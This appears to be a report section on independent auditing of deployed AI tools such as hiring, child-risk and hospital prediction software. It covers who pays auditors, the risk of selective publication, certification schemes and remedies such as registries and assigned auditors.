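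Schools have inspectors but no equivalent of NPL. Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, doesn't inspect AI tools themselves, although inspectors can consider how the tools affect pupils. The new biometric rules might cover a state school's use of face recognition, but not its use of marking software. A laboratory for education would be fairly cheap to set up. It could keep a private collection of essays by known authors, including many second-language writers, have several people mark each essay, and run every cheating detector and marking program on the collection. It would need new essays from time to time, because a product can't be tested fairly on essays that have leaked into its training data. Measuring whether an AI tutor helps pupils learn would still require classroom trials.

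## Private and independent auditors: access, payment and qualifications

Public laboratories and regulators can examine only a small share of the AI systems in use. Private firms also examine AI systems for a fee. A British government study counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK in 2024, 84 of them specialists (cited in Galdon Clavell and Magaard, *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, 2026).

How much a buyer can trust an audit depends partly on who hired the auditor. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements. In first-party assurance, a company checks its own product. A second-party auditor has a contract with the company it examines. A third-party auditor has no such contract, and in some other fields a government appoints it. An audit that a vendor buys is therefore second-party, although people often call it "third-party" or "independent". The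 UK government's assurance roadmap, for example, uses "third-party" for firms whose customers are the companies they assess.

### An audit engagement, step by step

Suppose the vendor of a résumé-screening program hires a firm to audit it.

1. The vendor chooses the auditor and agrees a fee. It can pick a firm known for mild reports, and the auditor knows that a harsh one may cost it next year's contract.
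2. They agree the scope. An audit of selection rates leaves out whether the scores predict job performance, and an audit of the model alone leaves out the thresholds that employers set. The auditor can do everything in the contract properly and never look at the main problem.
3. The vendor hands over data. Depending on the audit, the auditor may need the program's intended uses, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm, records of monitoring and updates, and documents on how the company manages it. The vendor may refuse on grounds of confidentiality, or may never have stored the records properly. It could also pick the most flattering ones, as an auditor of New York hiring tools warned.
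4. The auditor tests the program. Where no standard sets the measure or the pass mark, the auditor and the client have to choose them, and they can choose lenient ones.
5. The auditor delivers a report, and the contract determines who may publish it. If the vendor decides, it can post a good report and file a bad one.
6. The vendor decides what to fix. The auditor can't order changes, and without a second visit won't find out whether the vendor made any.

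Selective publication can mislead even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a tool is so close to the pass mark that an audit would pass it half the time, depending on which months and customers the auditor examines. If the results are independent, a vendor that buys three audits and publishes the best has a seven-in-eight chance (1 − 0.5³) of at least one pass. Readers of the published report can't tell that there were two others.

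### Cheap audits that depend on funders

Galdon Clavell and Magaard draw on a decade of work by Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the Barcelona study. They found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

In 2019 and 2020 Eticas audited a system that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk, so that local offices could decide whom to help first. An international funder had prompted the audit, and the auditors had broad access to data, but the audit was never published. It found that the system predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, not whether the child would be harmed. The developers had chosen that target from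 five candidates because it was the easiest to predict. A child whom the agency had never noticed could suffer serious harm and still get a low score. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had left them out of the training data.

The system's advertised score was 0.94 out of 1. It suggested alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores, and at that threshold it missed about one in four of the children who were later separated. Only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated. Among 10,000 children, it would therefore flag 500, of whom about 22 would be separated, and miss another eight. A caseworker who knew only the 0.94 score would place too much trust in both an alert and the absence of one.

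Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore can't say whether anyone acted on the recommendations, and they assume the system is still running.

The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned an audit of Robot Laura, software that predicts which Brazilian hospital patients will deteriorate. The audit became public, and it found that the software underestimated the risk for women aged 18 to 39. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call this audit second-party in one place and third-party in another, which suggests that even specialists use the terms loosely.

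Eticas also carried out 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with Germany's development agency, GIZ. The teams building the systems shared code, data and documents, and the assessors found risks worth fixing in every system. Many fixes were cheap because the projects were at an early stage. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the fixes included rebalancing the numbers of women and men in the training data and removing farmers' identities before releasing any records. But teams received no certificate, contract or extra funding, even for following every recommendation.

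Small teams did all this work on modest budgets. Eticas sells audits and is judging its own here, so its view that they were productive calls for some caution. It had also done several hundred earlier audits and assessments, so a newcomer would probably spend more. The stronger finding is that each engagement took place because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for it, and no law or funding rule required any of them.

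### A standard method, tried on two systems

A standard method would leave the client less room to choose a convenient scope. Kim and colleagues designed one that covers a system's whole life, from the decision to build it to monitoring in use. The assessor identifies the people who lead, design, build, install and use the system, and those it affects, then interviews them and collects data, code and documents. A grid describes four levels of practice for each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and the assessor grades both how people worked and what resulted. The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings, in language adapted from financial auditing:

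1. The assessor did not get enough access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of basic expectations.
3. The system meets basic expectations, without evidence of best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The first rating is a useful idea, because a client that withholds data gets a report that records the fact.

The researchers tried the method on a large company's tool for labelling business documents, interviewing four people, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, interviewing seven. The company had pushed ahead with the labelling tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, and had barely consulted the staff who were meant to use it. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The tool did badly in testing and never went into use. At the housing agency, a staff member wanted to know what effect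 the model had on people but had no way of finding out.

An accuracy test would probably have missed both problems. The trial shows that the method can find problems, but not that organisations improve by using it. The team collected no data on either system's results, so it tried only half of its method, and it interviewed nobody who needed housing. It also asked six specialists, found through professional contacts, for their opinion of the method. Most thought it sound, but one couldn't "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to outside assurance. A centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, partly funded the research.

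*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 works on audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. Nearly two-thirds of these works proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one.

### Britain's plan to raise the quality of auditors

A buyer can't easily tell a good auditor from a bad one. The British roadmap of September 2025 cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm. The government considered three ways to raise standards.

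| Option | What someone checks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Qualify people | An auditor's knowledge, skills and conduct | Few suitable courses, and no agreed list of skills |
| Certify methods | A procedure, such as a bias audit | Slow and costly, while good practice is still changing |
| Accredit firms | Whether a firm is competent, impartial and consistent | Few standards to judge it against |

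The government decided to start with individual auditors, largely because the other two options need settled methods. An official certificate for one kind of bias audit could suggest that experts agree on the method when they don't, and would make it harder to update. Experience in cybersecurity was also discouraging. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. A trained auditor can adapt to a new method, and computing already has professional bodies that could run a register. However, the government thought it was too early for a regulated profession, and it left the certification of AI products out of the plan.

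In June 2026 a consortium led by BCS, the British professional body for computing, began work. Its other members include NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the standards body BSI and the accreditation body UKAS. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, it has an initial year to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a list of the information that auditors need from clients. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that all three were still in progress in September. BSI sells certificates and audits, so it is helping to define the skills expected in its own market, though this may be unavoidable because expertise is scarce.

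The roadmap also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes a new centre at NPL as part of that fund. The government awarded NPL the contract without competition, for £10.5 million before tax over four years, according to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). If the fund covers the whole contract, about £500,000 is left for everyone else. But in September techUK was still describing the fund as opening for applications, so the centre may also have other funding. The contract emphasises "highly capable AI systems", which suggests that tools that score résumés or predict dropout won't be the priority.

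### Certifying a management system is not testing a tool

Accreditation has moved faster than the new profession of AI auditing. UKAS checks the firms that issue certificates, but doesn't test AI itself. BSI (2025) announced that in November 2025 it became the first firm UKAS accredited to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. In August 2026, PECB (2026) became the first body with UKAS accreditation to certify individual auditors for the same standard.

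ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation governs its AI: who is responsible, how staff assess risks, what controls they use and how they review and improve them. If the maker of a cheating detector has a risk policy, a named manager and a complaints procedure, an auditor can confirm that these exist and that staff follow them. But the auditor doesn't run the detector on 300 honest essays by second-language writers and count the flags, and the certificate doesn't state a false positive rate. A test like NPL's, by contrast, measures how a particular version performs under particular conditions, but it doesn't show whether the company would notice if the next version were worse.

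A buyer needs both a certificate covering the company's AI governance and a test of the product, and can easily mistake one for the other. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) described the certificate as assurance that companies' "AI systems meet internationally recognised governance benchmarks", which a hurried purchasing manager could read as a statement about the product. BSI sells certification and also a separate service that tests algorithms and data, so its name on a document doesn't show which check took place.

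### Whom the market serves

The best argument for a market of auditors is that most schools and small employers will never employ an AI tester. Demand for audits can also develop without a law requiring them. Investors, insurers and purchasing teams increasingly ask for evidence about AI, according to techUK, and a company that loses sales for lack of an audit has a reason to get one.

Critics fear that companies will mostly pay auditors for reassurance. A vendor that needs a certificate to win a contract wants the cheapest and quickest one, and an auditor that keeps finding serious faults may lose clients to one that doesn't. In *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, Partnership on AI lists how to avoid "performative compliance" among the questions it is still trying to answer in 2026.

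A market for audits will probably be fairly good at finding errors that harm the client, but poor at finding those that harm applicants, pupils or passers-by, who aren't the auditor's customers. An insurer, for example, has good reason to want an honest audit of a pricing model that loses money. It has much less reason to look for careful drivers who overpay, as long as they don't switch insurers.

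Qualifications don't remove that problem. The accountants' body ICAEW welcomed the roadmap's attention to independence, competence and ethics, which its own code also requires (ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*). But financial auditors had licences, exams and detailed standards long before Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to it. After the collapse, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created an oversight board funded by a levy, but companies still pay their own auditors.

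### Changing who chooses and who pays

A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. If 200 vendors each paid £5,000 a year, the fund could buy 20 audits a year at £50,000 each, and every vendor would face a one-in-ten annual chance of an audit it couldn't influence.

A trial in pollution control offers unusually direct evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke. The true figure was 59%. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These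 auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the trial can't show whether assignment and pay would have worked without the repeat measurements.

A second firm can repeat an AI audit if the first auditor keeps the data. It could recalculate a hiring tool's selection rates in about a day, but it would struggle to check a judgement that a company's oversight is "adequate", so assigning auditors would improve some kinds of audit more than others. The regulator also has to be competent and willing, which is a particular concern when the government that appoints the auditor is promoting the system, as with police cameras.

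Aviation shows that even a good audit regime depends on repeated audits. Davis and colleagues describe an industry with outside auditors, traceable procedures, and tests of the whole system for faults that arise at that level. Yet two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing had updated control software without adequate review.

A legal right to access systems would help researchers whom nobody has hired. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link people's records, but couldn't get access, so it published its method and human rights findings instead. In Buenos Aires, campaigners sued over the city's face recognition system, and court-ordered examinations found searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list of fugitives the system was limited to. The court declared the system unconstitutional.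 But lawsuits are a slow way to get data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but it doesn't let them request data from the makers of hiring software or police cameras.

Confidentiality is now a weaker excuse for refusing auditors access. The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure environments in which an evaluator can run tests without taking the model or data away. Somebody would still have to pay the researchers, who may choose to test systems they find interesting rather than more important ones.

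Publishing methods is the cheapest remedy. GIZ and Eticas released their assessment guide, so later teams don't have to write their own questions and templates. Testers can publish a method but keep the test data private so that vendors can't tune their products to it.

An auditor could also register the scope, the measures and the pass mark before seeing any data, as the Sierra Leone researchers did with their trial plan. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials. The share with positive results fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards. Other changes in research may explain part of the fall, but it suggests that researchers had had a lot of freedom to choose which results to report. A public register would also have revealed the two audits that the résumé vendor paid for and hid.

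A register has no power to compel anyone to submit a finished report, so the duty to publish has to be in the contract before the auditor starts. Whoever pays for a system can insist on this duty. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year of dedicated funding for AI in developing countries. As far as they know, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. A police force or a school district could put such a condition in its next purchase contract.
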